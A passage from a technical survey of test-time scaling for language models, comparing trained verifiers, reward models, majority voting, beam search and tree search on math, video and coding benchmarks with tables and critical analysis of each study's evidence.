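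Gan and colleagues found that outcome labels improved their own PRM. In mathematics, the labels also improved an existing method called CRM, raising its average best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.1% to 73.4%.

### Trained verifiers against votes

Liu compared four trained verifiers with two kinds of vote on the same 12 solutions per problem from Qwen3-235B. The trained verifiers were the Qwen team's PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters; AceMath-72B-RM, an outcome reward model for mathematics; and ThinkPRM, a generative verifier with 14 billion parameters. Liu also prompted Qwen3-235B to judge its own solutions, scoring each from 0 to 10.

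For cross-model consensus, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing the pool. Each candidate's score was the number of these models that gave the same answer, and ties went to the answer that was more common in the pool. All figures are percentages.

| Selector | MATH-500 (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
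| Majority vote | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Generator as prompted judge | 93.2 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath ORM, 72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Cross-model consensus | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Oracle | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

The majority vote beat three of the four trained verifiers on MATH-500, which resembles their training data, and all four on GPQA. On AIME 2024, AceMath picked correct solutions to six more problems than the vote did, and the larger Qwen PRM to four more, while the other two verifiers each got one fewer. On AIME 2025, no trained verifier differed from the vote by more than one problem.

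Cross-model consensus was best or joint best on every benchmark. On AIME 2024 it solved six more problems than the majority vote, and it can't have missed any that the majority vote solved, because it matched the oracle. Liu's bootstrap test puts the probability of such a lead arising by chance at 0.1%, and the simpler count from earlier puts it at 1.6%. On MATH-500 it led AceMath by five problems, which was not statistically significant. The AIME 2025 result is uncertain because one of Liu's appendix tables gives 33.3% for the same panel instead of 40.0%.

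The four trained verifiers differ in size, base model and training data, so the results can't show whether AceMath did well because it is an ORM. Comparing the two 72-billion-parameter models removes the difference in size. The ORM did better than the PRM on three of the four benchmarks and worse on GPQA.

The GPQA results need the most caution, because the earlier doubts about Liu's grading apply here too and the AceMath and Qwen verifiers specialise in mathematics. ThinkPRM ranked last among the trained verifiers, although Khalifa and colleagues had found it better than discriminative PRMs on a different set of solutions to a subset of GPQA.

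Liu's system took a majority vote instead of using the verifier when the verifier's AUROC was below 0.6. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Only ThinkPRM on GPQA fell below the threshold, at 0.56. The table gives its result without the fallback, which would have raised it from 26.8% to 33.3%. Using such a fallback requires labelled solutions from the same kind of problem.

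AUROC is a poor guide to how well a verifier selects. ThinkPRM reached 0.81 on AIME 2024 and still did worse than the vote. On MATH-500, AceMath had a lower AUROC than the larger Qwen PRM, 0.78 against 0.86, but chose better solutions. Liu's AUROC compares solutions to different problems, so a verifier can do well on it by giving high scores to every solution to an easy problem, which doesn't help best-of-N selection.

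A majority vote can also beat a trained verifier on samples from a model that reasons at length. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a discriminative verifier on right and wrong solutions from ten reasoning models. It then chose among 32 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with these results in percent:

| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
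|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |

Best-of-32 beat a single sample on all four benchmarks but lost to the vote on the three mathematics sets. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as the generator, and read only the final write-up of each solution, without the long reasoning before it. A larger verifier might have done better. The reported margins of error are at most 0.6 points, but they cover only the random choice of 32 solutions from a larger stored set. They don't include the uncertainty that comes from the small number of AIME problems.

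Scoring 32 solutions with this verifier took only 2% as much computation as generating them. Heimdall, a generative verifier built on the same 32-billion-parameter model as the generator, took about one and a half times as much computation to critique each solution once as the generator took to produce the solutions. Liu's panel needs three complete solutions from large models for each problem. Readers can't see these differences in computation when verifiers are compared on one pool of solutions unless the researchers report them.

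### Problems where the right answer is in the minority

A learned verifier can improve on a vote only when the vote picks a wrong answer and at least one of the sampled solutions is correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) separates these cases from the rest. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that Korman first trained on each task until it stopped improving.

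The verifier began as a copy of the generator. Korman trained it to reproduce the generator's reasoning when given both the problem and the answer, and its score is the average log-probability of that reasoning:

s = log q(C | P, A) / (|C| + 1)

Here q is the verifier's probability, P is the problem, A is the generator's answer and C is its reasoning, which is |C| tokens long. The extra 1 counts the token that ends the reasoning. A second term in the loss pushes the average log-probability of solutions with right answers above that of solutions with wrong answers, by a margin of 1. Without this term, the model tended to ignore the answer. The verifier is discriminative because it doesn't generate any text.

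Korman tested it on GSM8K and on Countdown, where the task is to combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The test used 32 samples per problem and included only problems with both right and wrong solutions among the samples, because every selector would score the same on the others. The table divides the included problems by whether right solutions were a minority or a majority of the samples.

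| Problems | Number | Learned verifier | Majority vote | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right solutions in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, right solutions in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, right solutions in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, right solutions in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, the verifier was twice as accurate as the vote on problems where most of the sampled solutions were wrong. It gained about 27 problems there but lost about 23 among the problems that the vote almost always got right. Overall, the verifier scored 76.5% and the vote 75.4%, a difference that Korman describes as within noise.

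The same arithmetic applies to any verifier. Let v be the share of problems on which the vote is right, and h the share on which it is wrong but the pool holds a right solution. If the verifier is right on a fraction r of the second group and wrong on a fraction l of the first, its gain over the vote is

rh − lv

On MATH-500 in Liu's experiment, the vote got 476 of the 500 problems right (v = 95.2%), and for another 17 (h = 3.4%) it chose a wrong answer although a correct solution was among the samples. A verifier that picked a correct solution for half of those 17 would still score below the vote if it got more than 1.8% of the 476 wrong. On AIME 2024, v was 36.7% and h was 20%, so a verifier that again corrected half of such errors could get up to 27% of the vote's successes wrong and still match the vote's accuracy. A verifier can therefore look better on a hard benchmark than on an easy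 one without being any better at judging solutions.

This doesn't explain the results on GPQA, where all four trained verifiers did worse than the vote despite plenty of room to improve on it. The vote missed 39 problems for which the pool contained a right answer.

The learned verifier's clearest success was on Countdown, where it raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 96.9%. But choosing the solution with the shortest reasoning scored 86.9%, because the generator tends to write out many attempts when it is failing. The same rule scored only 69.9% on GSM8K, below the vote. Countdown also doesn't require a learned verifier, since a short program can evaluate each expression and compare it with the target.

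### Selecting a solution or solving the problem again

A capable verifier can answer the question itself and then pick the candidate that agrees with its answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measures how much of a verifier's success comes from this, using multiple-choice questions about videos. Qwen3.5-27B produced eight candidate solutions per question, and a second model was given the video and the candidates and chose an answer. The second model then answered the same questions without the candidates. The researchers call the difference between its accuracy with and without the candidates the selection increment.

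All the verifiers were prompted judges. On Video-Holmes, which has 1,837 questions with six options each, a majority vote scored 58.9% and the oracle scored 78.8%.

| Verifier | Answering alone | Choosing from the pool | Selection increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-V | 32.5% | 51.8% | 19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | 17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | 7.9 |
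| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | 2.5 |

The weakest model gained most from seeing the candidates, but its choices were still seven points worse than the vote. Only the two strongest models beat the vote. A large selection increment therefore mostly indicates that a model is poor at answering by itself, and is weak evidence of whether the model is worth using as a verifier.

Even the best result on this benchmark is uncertain. Verifiers sometimes returned answers that were not in the pool, and the usual scoring counts such answers when they are correct. When the researchers counted only answers from the pool and corrected for the number of comparisons, the lead over the vote was no longer statistically significant.

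On TempCompass, a second benchmark, Muse Spark chose the right answer from the other model's eight samples 87.2% of the time, eight points above the vote. When it answered without seeing those samples, it was right about 88.3% of the time. Someone with access to Muse Spark would have done better to ask it directly.

A larger gap between the vote and the oracle did not reliably mean a larger gain over the vote. On TempCompass, where the gap was about 11 points, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the vote by 9.4 points. On MLVU-Test, where the gap was about 14 points, it scored two points below the vote, though that difference was not significant. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark did worse than the vote.

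The same check shows that cross-model consensus led Liu's table largely because the panel was good at solving the problems. The models on the panel solve each problem themselves, so they bring in knowledge the generator may lack. The full panel scored 70.0% on AIME 2024 when it answered directly, while the most any selector could score from Qwen3-235B's pool was 56.7%. Restricting the panel to that pool therefore lowered its score by four problems. Choosing from the pool was one point better than answering directly on MATH-500 and one point worse on GPQA.

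This also makes the comparison with trained verifiers uneven. A PRM gets only the problem and the candidate solutions, while the panel adds three new solutions from other large models. A fairer comparison would add those three solutions to the pool and have every selector choose from all 15.

### When a rule can check the answer

Voting also works less well on problems with many valid answers, because votes are split among different correct answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) compares selectors on questions about cause and effect, using 1,111 stored pools of eight solutions based on 126 problems. To keep the comparison even, it includes only pools with a score from every method.

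Skywork Reward V2, a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters, was the best general-purpose selector, picking a correct solution in 30.5% of pools. A symbolic checker, which tests each candidate against formal rules, did 11.6 points better. At least one of the eight solutions was correct in 51.8% of pools, so the checker achieved a little over half of the improvement over the reward model that a perfect verifier would have. The 1,111 pools come from only 126 problems, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,111 separate problems would. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the checker's lead is 8.2 to 15.0 points.

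## Which verifier best guides search before solutions are finished?

Best-of-N applies its verifier only after the generator has finished every solution. If the generator tends to make a mistake in the second step, it uses most of its computation to finish solutions that are already wrong. A search system instead uses the verifier to score partial solutions, drops the weakest and has the generator continue the others.

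Scoring a partial solution is harder than scoring a finished one because there is no final answer yet. Mistakes also do more harm. If the verifier underrates one correct solution in best-of-N, another may still be chosen, but when a search drops a partial solution, it loses every solution that could have followed from it.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) quantifies this asymmetry for logic puzzles. If a solver wrongly abandons a promising state with probability α at each of M branch points, the bound on its chance of success is (1 − α)^M, which shrinks quickly as M grows. Wrongly continuing from a hopeless state only adds work, at most the size of the hopeless branch. This second result assumes an exhaustive search, but a language model's search is never exhaustive, so exploring a hopeless branch also leaves less compute for better ones.

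### Beam search with numbers

Beam search is the simplest method and the one researchers have tested most. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the generator writes N candidate first steps and a PRM scores them. The system keeps the best N/M, and the generator writes M possible next steps for each, which brings the number of candidates back to N. The process repeats until the solutions are complete.

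Take N = 4 and M = 2 on the problem whose answer is 42:

| Step | Candidates and scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P 0.80, Q 0.65, R 0.60, S 0.20 | P and Q |
| 2 | P1 0.70, P2 0.40, Q1 0.85, Q2 0.30 | P1 and Q1 |
| 3 | P1a 0.75 (answers 36), P1b 0.30 (49), Q1a 0.90 (42), Q1b 0.80 (42) | Finished |

A weighted vote gives 42 a total of 1.70 and 36 a total of 0.75, so the system returns 42. The generator wrote 12 steps, the same number that four separate three-step solutions would have needed, but half of the finished solutions descend from Q1.

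Suppose the PRM had instead scored Q at 0.55. The system would have kept P and R and dropped Q. If only Q leads to the right answer, 42, no later score could have recovered it. Best-of-4 would have finished one solution from each of the four openings and judged Q's at the end.

Lookahead search is meant to make the early scores more reliable. To score a step, the system has the generator continue from it for up to k more steps, then uses the PRM's score at the end of that continuation. This multiplies the compute required by about k + 1.

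Monte Carlo tree search can also return to a branch it has neglected. In the version described by Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, each round starts at the problem and repeatedly moves to the next step with the highest value of

μ + 1.25√(ln N_parent / N_step)

Here μ is the step's estimated reward, N_step is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_parent is the number of visits to the step before it. Suppose a step with ten visits has two continuations, one with μ = 0.7 and seven visits, the other with μ = 0.5 and three. The formula gives 1.42 for the first and 1.60 for the second, so the search tries the second despite its lower estimated reward. It then adds new steps there, has the generator complete them, scores the results and updates the estimates along the path.

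### Verifiers that can score unfinished work

Guiding search requires estimating whether a partial solution can still lead to the right answer, which is what value models are trained to do. A PRM trained to judge correctness may give a high score to a correct step that leads to a dead end.

Some rules also apply to partial work. A proof assistant can check each step of an unfinished proof and show what remains to be proved, though a valid step may not lead to a complete proof. Rules can also reduce the work of a learned scorer. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026), a symbolic check discards invalid steps before the PRM scores the others. If two of eight candidates fail the check, the PRM scores only six, and the check takes almost no compute by comparison.

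Votes need final answers and most tests need a complete program, so voting and testing can guide search only through rollouts, in which the generator finishes each partial solution. With eight candidates and four rollouts each, the generator would have to write 32 endings at every step.

The generator's own probabilities are available at every step without any training, but they guide search poorly. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reports a rare comparison in which only the source of the score changed. It used the same beam search with perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the generator, and with a PRM, which is a parametric verifier. Widening the beam from one to four with perplexity left a Qwen model's accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for a Llama model and 3.9 for a Mistral model. With the PRM, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral,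 from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. The declines with perplexity are uncertain, since the Llama result had a standard error of 3.4 points, but the PRM's advantage is clear.

### Difficulty, generator and verifier

Snell and colleagues tested search on 500 MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They found that a PRM trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit, probably because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that dataset, so they trained a PRM on rollouts from their own generator. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts, and compared budgets of 4 to 256 solutions.

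At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. The lead shrank as the budget grew, and beam search often ended up behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of computation. The averages hide large differences between problems:

- On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew.
- On the third and fourth levels, it consistently beat best-of-N.
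- On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues attribute the declines to search overoptimising the PRM's scores. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

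The best method also depends on the generator and the PRM. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined Llama and Qwen generators of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with seven open PRMs. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, search guided by PRMs from Skywork or the Qwen team improved steadily as computation increased. Search guided by Math-Shepherd's PRM or those of RLHFlow, an open-source project, did worse than a majority vote, and those PRMs usually worked better with best-of-N. Errors in a PRM's scores for an unfamiliar generator's solutions do more damage when the scores are used to select every step than when they are used only to select a finished solution.

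Small generators gained more from search than from best-of-N. For generators with fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search was better on harder ones. For the largest, with 72 billion parameters, best-of-N was best at every difficulty. For sizes in between, a variant that splits the search into independent trees did well on easy and medium problems.

PRMs also differ in the length of solution they favour. With the same generator and nominal budget, search generated nearly twice as many tokens with one RLHFlow PRM as with the other. The first PRM was also trained on longer solutions, averaging 333 tokens against 237. Searches with the same nominal budget can therefore use very different amounts of compute.

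The title's claim rests on MATH-500, where Llama-3.2-1B scored 72.2% with a budget of 512 and Llama-3.1-405B scored 71.4% with one attempt. On AIME 2024, the small model scored 10.0% and the large one 23.3%. A larger verifier also helped Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 91.0% on MATH-500 with a PRM ten times its size and 88.0% with one its own size.

Later generators seem to benefit less. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that wider beams made DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B much less accurate, while the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B stayed about the same or fell slightly.

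### Search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied how verifier-guided search performs as the budget grows. They tested PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's data and outcome-supervised value models, which two of them had helped introduce. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K or MATH. In two further tests, they removed either Level 4 or Level 5 problems from the MATH training data and tested on the removed level.

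Their beam search kept b partial solutions at each step and wrote eight continuations of each, ending with b finished solutions. They compared its coverage with that of b independent samples. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by over 20 points with one finished solution, but it was behind at 16 and trailed by about five points at 32. On MATH, sampling overtook search guided by a value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

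The table gives search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. MATH's difficulty levels run from 1 (easiest) to 5.

| Problems | Value model, 1 finished solution | Value model, 32 finished solutions | PRM, 1 finished solution | PRM, 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 | 18.9 | −24.4 |
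| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

Search fell furthest behind on the harder levels, where people most want it to help, and further still on levels missing from the training data. With the same number of finished solutions, the value model beat the PRM in all but one comparison. This favours value models for guiding search, but the comparison is confounded because the Math-Shepherd data was noisy and lacked some labels, and the PRM guided a generator fine-tuned on different solutions.

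Comparing search with independent sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions favors search. With eight continuations per step, search generates about as much text for one finished solution as independent sampling does for eight. Eight samples would have had much higher coverage than the single sample in the comparison. At equal computation, search's early lead might therefore disappear, and its later deficit would be larger.

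Coverage, on the other hand, makes repeated sampling look better than it is, because it ignores whether a verifier could pick out the correct solution. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that coverage is the right measure in areas such as theorem proving, where a checker can recognise a correct solution. There, a poor step scorer can discard proofs that the checker would have accepted.

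### How search loses the right answer

A search can fail because the generator never produces a viable step or because the verifier discards all the viable ones. A step is viable if the right answer is still reachable from it. To separate the two causes, Yu and colleagues ran 4 rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and counted a candidate as viable if any rollout reached the right answer. When a value model kept 8 of 64 candidates, the verifier's selection caused 77% to 89% of the failures. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a lucky rollout can make a bad step look viable.

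They also varied the number of candidates for the first step, up to 256. With more candidates, there was more likely to be at least one viable candidate, but the verifier was hardly more likely to keep a viable one, and sometimes less likely. Failures were most common where few candidates were viable.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, give a statistical reason. The more nonviable candidates there are, the higher the top score among them is likely to be. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of outscoring the only viable candidate. If the system keeps only the top candidate, it loses the viable one 13% of the time when there are seven nonviable candidates and 72% of the time when there are 63. Keeping eight candidates would help a great deal, because the system would then lose the viable one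 only if at least eight others outscored it. In practice it would help less, because a PRM that overrates one bad step will often overrate similar ones.

### Relying less on the scores

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first replaces the strict ranking with a random draw that favours high scores, giving a candidate with score v a weight of e^(v/T). The second has the generator finish each partial solution once, then combines the verifier's scores for the partial and finished solutions. The table shows by how many percentage points each remedy raised the share of selections that kept at least one viable candidate.

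| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, not in training | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, T = 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random draw, T = 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Equal mix of the two scores | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Score of the finished solution only | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate at T = 10 is at most 1.11 times as likely to be drawn as the worst. This almost random choice kept a viable candidate more often than the value model's ranking did, which suggests that the model ranks candidates poorly. However, the measure counts only whether at least one viable candidate survives, which favours a varied selection. Yu and colleagues also don't report how many more problems either remedy solved.

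Other researchers have built full methods on similar ideas. Joo and Klabjan keep candidates that score well but differ from each other, so that candidates sharing one type of scoring error can't fill the whole beam. They report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search without extra training. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lets the search undo earlier steps and proves that this limits how much errors build up, under certain assumptions about the verifier. It does not establish when ordinary training produces verifiers that meet these assumptions.

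Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, replace the competition between candidates with a separate decision on each one. The generator proposes a step, and the system accepts it with probability

(V × Q)^α

where V is a PRM's estimate that the step is correct, Q is a value model's estimate that the solution will succeed from there, and α sets how much the scores count. A step that only restates the problem might have V = 0.9 and Q = 0.3, so with α = 1 the system accepts it 27% of the time. After five rejections, it draws one of the five, favouring those with higher scores. It builds several solutions separately in this way and takes a majority vote, so one bad decision affects only one of the voters. Fadeeva and colleagues report higher average accuracy than voting and beam search on five benchmarks. All five proposals failed in about 46% of steps at α =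 1, so the method often had to fall back on the final draw.

### A scorer trained alongside the generator

Jin and colleagues address the mismatch between a PRM and an unfamiliar generator by training the two together. Their system stores the generator's correct solutions. A scoring network f learns to tell the steps of these stored solutions from the steps the generator is currently writing, and the generator learns from both the resulting step rewards and the correctness of its final answers. The reward for a step works out as

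r = f − log π

where π is the probability that the generator writes that step. No one has to label steps, and the scorer keeps adapting as the generator changes. After training, the same reward serves as a PRM for search.

Both networks were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 questions. On AMC and MATH-500, beam search, Monte Carlo tree search and best-of-N with the new PRM all beat a majority vote over the same number of solutions, and tree search benefited most.

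Jin and colleagues compared their PRM with others using only best-of-64, on three mathematics benchmarks and four generators. Theirs beat Math-Shepherd's by 2.4% and EurusPRM, an implicit PRM, by 1.4% on average. They therefore show that their PRM can guide search, but they don't support the title's claim that it guides search better than its rivals. In another test, which compared whole systems, theirs averaged 61.3% with best-of-64, against 55.6% for PRIME, a similar method. Almost all of that gap was already there with single attempts (55.3% against 50.2%).

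### Checking less often

A verifier that checks partial solutions less often has fewer chances to discard a good one. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) introduced a search method in which the number of steps between checks can vary. Checking after every step gives beam search, and longer intervals bring the method closer to best-of-N.

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) proposes GRACE, which chooses the interval for each problem from an estimate of its difficulty. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a matched budget, GRACE scored 78.5% on MATH-500, beam search with a PRM scored 76.1%, and best-of-N with an ORM scored 73.8%. On AIME, GRACE scored 36.7% and beam search scored 33.3%, a difference of one problem.

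The results for the fixed methods on MATH-500 are more informative:

| Method | Easy, 4 solutions | Hard, 4 solutions | Easy, 32 solutions | Hard, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with an ORM | 88.3% | 41.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% |
| Beam search with a PRM | 85.7% | 43.8% | 87.4% | 63.1% |
| GRACE | 88.1% | 45.3% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

Krasniqi and colleagues write that the PRM wins at every difficulty when the budget is high, but in the table the ORM is ahead on easy problems at both budgets. This agrees with what Snell and colleagues found about difficulty. On hard problems, though, beam search's lead grew with the budget, whereas Yu and colleagues saw search fall behind.

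The theory behind GRACE is less convincing. It gives the probability of returning a correct answer as

F = 1 − (1 − δ)^N(1 − P_sel)

where δ is the chance that one solution is correct and P_sel is the chance that the verifier picks a correct one. If the verifier never does, F should be zero, but the formula then gives 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is the oracle accuracy. GRACE's published algorithm also generates complete solutions before scoring them, so as written it chooses how finely to score a finished solution and doesn't guide search.

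*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) screens steps with checks that use less compute than the PRM. The generator writes each step as an operation with explicit inputs. Fixed rules reject faulty steps, such as those that use an undefined symbol or contradict a known constraint. A small learned scorer ranks the remaining steps, and the PRM checks only the most promising ones. The number it checks depends on how widely the predicted scores vary.

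With Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, this solved 55.2% of the problems with an average of 44.8 PRM calls. Beam search solved 51.8% with 64 calls, and best-of-64 solved 42.4%. That is 30% fewer calls than beam search, although the abstract says 44%. Adding the parts one at a time shows where the gain came from:

| Version | PRM calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PRM checks every step | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| Rules first | 58.0 | 47.6% |
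| Rules and a ranking by estimated distance to the goal | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The rules, the only non-parametric part, removed 9% of the calls and added 2.6 points. The learned ranking and the adaptive number of checks added the other 7.6 points. A PRM call also takes little compute compared with writing a step, so the savings would matter more with a generative verifier that writes a critique each time.

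### Step checks for coding agents

A coding agent works through a long series of actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. Sampling and comparing several actions at every point takes a lot of compute, and most actions are routine. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) therefore first scores the agent's proposed action with a 4-billion-parameter generative verifier. If the score is above a threshold, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and the verifier picks the best.

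To train it, the team collected 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had stronger and weaker models suggest other actions at each step. They carried out the suggested actions to see their results, and GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric and scored the actions. This gave 30,000 labelled actions from 6,000 steps.

The table shows the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each of two agents solved, and the cost relative to running the agent alone. The whole-run method uses the prompted judge from Kwok and colleagues to choose among three runs.

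| Strategy | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Choose among three whole runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Every step, agent judges itself | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained 4B verifier | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, untrained 4B verifier | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
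| Selected steps, trained 4B verifier | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
| Oracle, three whole runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |

The trained verifier compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps, or between one and two actions per task. With MiniMax-M2.7, it gained about nine of the 500 tasks, which is not much more than chance could produce, since results without a verifier varied by about 1.4 points between runs. The untrained verifier achieved most of that gain. The team also chose the threshold on 202 of those 500 tasks and left the small verifier's computation out of the cost. The evidence that selective checking saves money is stronger, since it did at least about as well as the alternatives for roughly a third to a half of the price.

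Comparing alternatives more often sometimes lowered the share of tasks solved. On the 202 tasks, the agent alone solved 68.5%. With a version of the verifier trained without written rubrics, it solved 72.3% when the verifier compared alternatives at 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when it did so at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier learned from clearly different actions, whereas an agent's own alternatives are often nearly the same. The verifier may therefore be better at noticing a doubtful action than at choosing a replacement. When MiniMax-M2.7 chose the replacement instead, at a threshold that triggered comparisons at about 5% of steps, the share of solved tasks rose from 72.0% to 73.3%, though this difference is also well within the variation between runs.

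## What is gained by combining filters, votes and learned scores?

Weighted voting is the simplest way to combine a vote with a learned score. It returns the answer whose solutions have the highest total score:

returned answer = argmax over a of Σᵢ sᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

Here sᵢ is the score of solution i and aᵢ is its answer. With the ORM scores from the six-solution example, 42 gets 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40 from D and E, 36 gets 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.20 from A, B and C, and 49 gets 0.40. The system returns the right answer, 42, although 36 has more votes.

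In a large pool, an answer's total depends on how often the generator gives it and on the average score of the solutions that reach it. The wrong answer 36 is 1.5 times as common as 42, so solutions that answer 42 have to score more than 1.5 times as high on average. They average 0.70, against 0.40 for 36, a ratio of 1.75, so 42 wins. If the right answer appeared in one solution in a hundred and a wrong one in half of them, the ratio of average scores would have to exceed 50. This is why weighted voting didn't select the rare correct answers in the experiment of Brown and colleagues. Weighted voting helps when the right answer is already fairly common, as in Uesato and colleagues' test on GSM8K.

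Suppose the scorer overrates A and gives it 0.95. Best-of-N now returns A, and weighted voting also returns 36, by 1.45 to 1.40. In a pool of 100, a single overrated solution would still decide best-of-N but would have much less effect on the weighted vote. If the scorer overrates every solution that makes A's mistake, however, a larger pool doesn't help either method.

In this case, applying the multiple-of-7 rule first solves the problem by removing A, B and C whatever their scores. The answer 42 then beats 49 by 1.40 to 0.40. The rule can't separate 42 from 49, and the scorer can't detect that 36 is impossible, so each makes up for the other's weakness. The order also matters, because treating the rule as another score would only have lowered A's total instead of removing A.

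### Tests and a learned scorer on the same repairs

Jain and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a non-parametric and a parametric verifier, running both on the same 26 attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Used alone, each verifier levelled off at about 43% of tasks solved, while combining the two raised this to 51.0%.

For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the model-written tests separated the best-ranked correct repairs from the incorrect ones. Many tests passed on the original faulty code, so they didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct repair, mainly because the tests had errors. Correct and incorrect repairs therefore often tied. On a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the tests accepted incorrect repairs and rejected correct ones.

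The learned scorer rarely produces ties, but its evidence is less direct. It reads the final repair and the full record of the agent's work, including the agent's stated thoughts. A version that read only the repair solved 37.6% of the tasks instead of 42.8%. A version that read everything except the thoughts solved 41.4%, so most of the difference must come from the rest of the record, such as the commands the agent ran and their output, although Jain and colleagues conclude that the scorer relies heavily on the thoughts. Some of the record is good evidence, but in one case the scorer accepted a wrong repair while giving the most attention to passages in which the agent claimed that its fix worked.

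The combined score is

s = Topₙ(s_scorer) + s_tests

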